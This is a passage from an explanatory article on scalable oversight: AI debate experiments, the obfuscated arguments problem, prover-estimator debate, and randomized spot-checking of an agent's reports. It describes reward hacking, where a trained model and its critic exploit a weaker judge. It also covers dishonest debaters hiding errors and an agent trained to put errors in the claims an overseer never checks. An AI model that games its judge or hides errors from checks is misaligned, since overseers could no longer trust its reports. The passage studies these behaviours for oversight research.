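An argument in words can have the same structure if it forms a binary tree, with two supporting claims beneath each statement. At every level, the judge must be able to see that the two claims together justify the one above, and the opponent must know which claim is false. If the opponent chose at random each time, it would reach the incorrect invoice only once in 1,024 attempts.

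In an early test, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about handwritten digits by revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the programs could reveal only genuine pixels, so the test did not cover debates conducted in sentences, which can be false.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments on debate from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than they did alone.

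Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one. These are some of the results:

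| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement among individual people was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, this group seems to have had 92 members, in which case its true accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The people who read debates also started ten points lower than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. The results are therefore better evidence that debate can correct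 a mistaken belief than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

People can also respond to how a debater argues rather than to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about the culprit in detective stories. Changing how one side argued, without changing the evidence in the story, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only changes that had already swayed at least one language model, so ordinary differences in style may have a smaller effect.

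For AI judges, the quality of the critic matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver. It made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

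Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that one critique provided nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. An overseer could therefore ask a capable model for a single critique of a report, then check the objections.

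Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its approval as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell, much as human approval no longer tracked correctness in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Also training the model to criticise its own solutions kept the judge reliable for much longer.

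Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Accuracy also declined more slowly with debate, which is probably more valuable than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its critiques. They tested limits of up to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error.

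### Errors that neither side can locate

The search through the invoices fails if the opponent knows that the total is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics problems and found that the dishonest side could often construct an argument that put its opponent in this position. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick mathematical test proves that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but doesn't find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such divisors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but could reliably say which only by finding a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

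The dishonest debater can also complain that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Inspecting a single step is unlikely to help the judge, because every step of the honest proof is correct and almost every step of the dishonest one is too. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could learn that divisors are much harder to find than errors in a short proof, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

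If one of 1,024 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, the judge has to inspect 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, so debate saves almost no work. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it contains many errors. In the second case, a small random sample of the steps will usually reveal an error if the argument fails.

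An honest expert can lose for the same reason. The expert may be confident from long experience but able to justify the answer to a layperson only through a long argument in which every step has to be right.

The original theory of debate avoided this difficulty by assuming that the honest side had almost unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out this way can be too long even for an AI system to produce.

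### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later design in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

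Suppose the prover's argument has ten parts and one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks a part and says that 0.9 is too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 each time. One time in ten, the part is false and the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. The prover therefore can't expect to gain from hiding an error that it can't find itself.

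But a pessimistic estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures stability, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

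Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug holds unless a sixth of all the studies, a quarter of the favourable ones, turn out to be wrong. This gives a ρ of 4, so if each study has a 4% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 16% chance of being wrong. A conclusion that requires ten claims to be true has a ρ of 10, so if each claim has a 4% chance of being false, the conclusion has up to a 40% chance of being false.

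The guarantee therefore doesn't cover correct arguments that need many slightly uncertain claims to be true at once, and an honest prover with only such arguments may lose. But a dishonest prover can't win on average, whether or not its argument is stable, so when the method errs, it tends to reject true conclusions rather than accept false ones. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and it can sometimes create one by adding independent evidence.

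This is a mathematical result, and it has other conditions. The honest prover must know whether each claim it uses is true. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover. The upper limit on how much more rises with the number of parts, and is about 84 million times higher for ten parts than for two. The original proof also contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revised version corrected in July 2026.

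An overseer can apply the principle without running a debate. If a report's conclusion requires 30 claims to be true, the overseer can decline to rely on that conclusion even after finding no errors, and ask for an argument that would still hold if a few of its claims were wrong.

### Why a predictable checking rule is weak

An overseer who always checks the same kind of claim also leaves the same kind unchecked. Suppose a report contains one error, in either the bus grant or the fuel saving, and there is time to check only one of them. Checking a claim always reveals an error in it. An undetected error in the grant would do 3 units of harm, and one in the fuel saving would do 1. The obvious rule is to check the grant every time.

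If training has adapted the agent to that rule, the error will be in the fuel saving and will do 1 unit of harm. The overseer does better to check the grant 75% of the time and the fuel saving the other 25%. An error in the grant is then missed 25% of the time and does 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units of harm on average. An error in the fuel saving is missed 75% of the time and does 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 units on average. The average harm is therefore 0.75 units wherever the error is, down from 1.

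| How often the overseer checks the grant | Expected harm from an error in the grant | Expected harm from an error in the fuel saving | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The best frequency for checking the grant, p, makes the two expected harms equal, so 3(1 − p) = p and p = 0.75. Choosing by coin toss would allow an expected harm of 1.5, which is worse than the 1 allowed by always checking the grant. Random checking has to favour the claims where an error would do more harm. A third claim that could do only 0.1 units of harm if wrong would never be worth checking here, since the overseer already accepts an expected harm of 0.75.

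If the overseer rejects any report in which a check finds an error, putting errors in both claims wouldn't help a dishonest author, because checking either claim would reveal one.

The last column of the table shows that this protection allows more harm if errors are accidents and equally likely in both claims. Always checking the grant then allows 0.5 units of harm on average, while checking it 75% of the time allows 0.75. A school district that uses an agent once, and whose checks have not influenced the agent's training, should check the grant. A company that trains its agent on the results of its own checks has more reason to choose at random, and should choose which claim to check only after the agent has finished the report.
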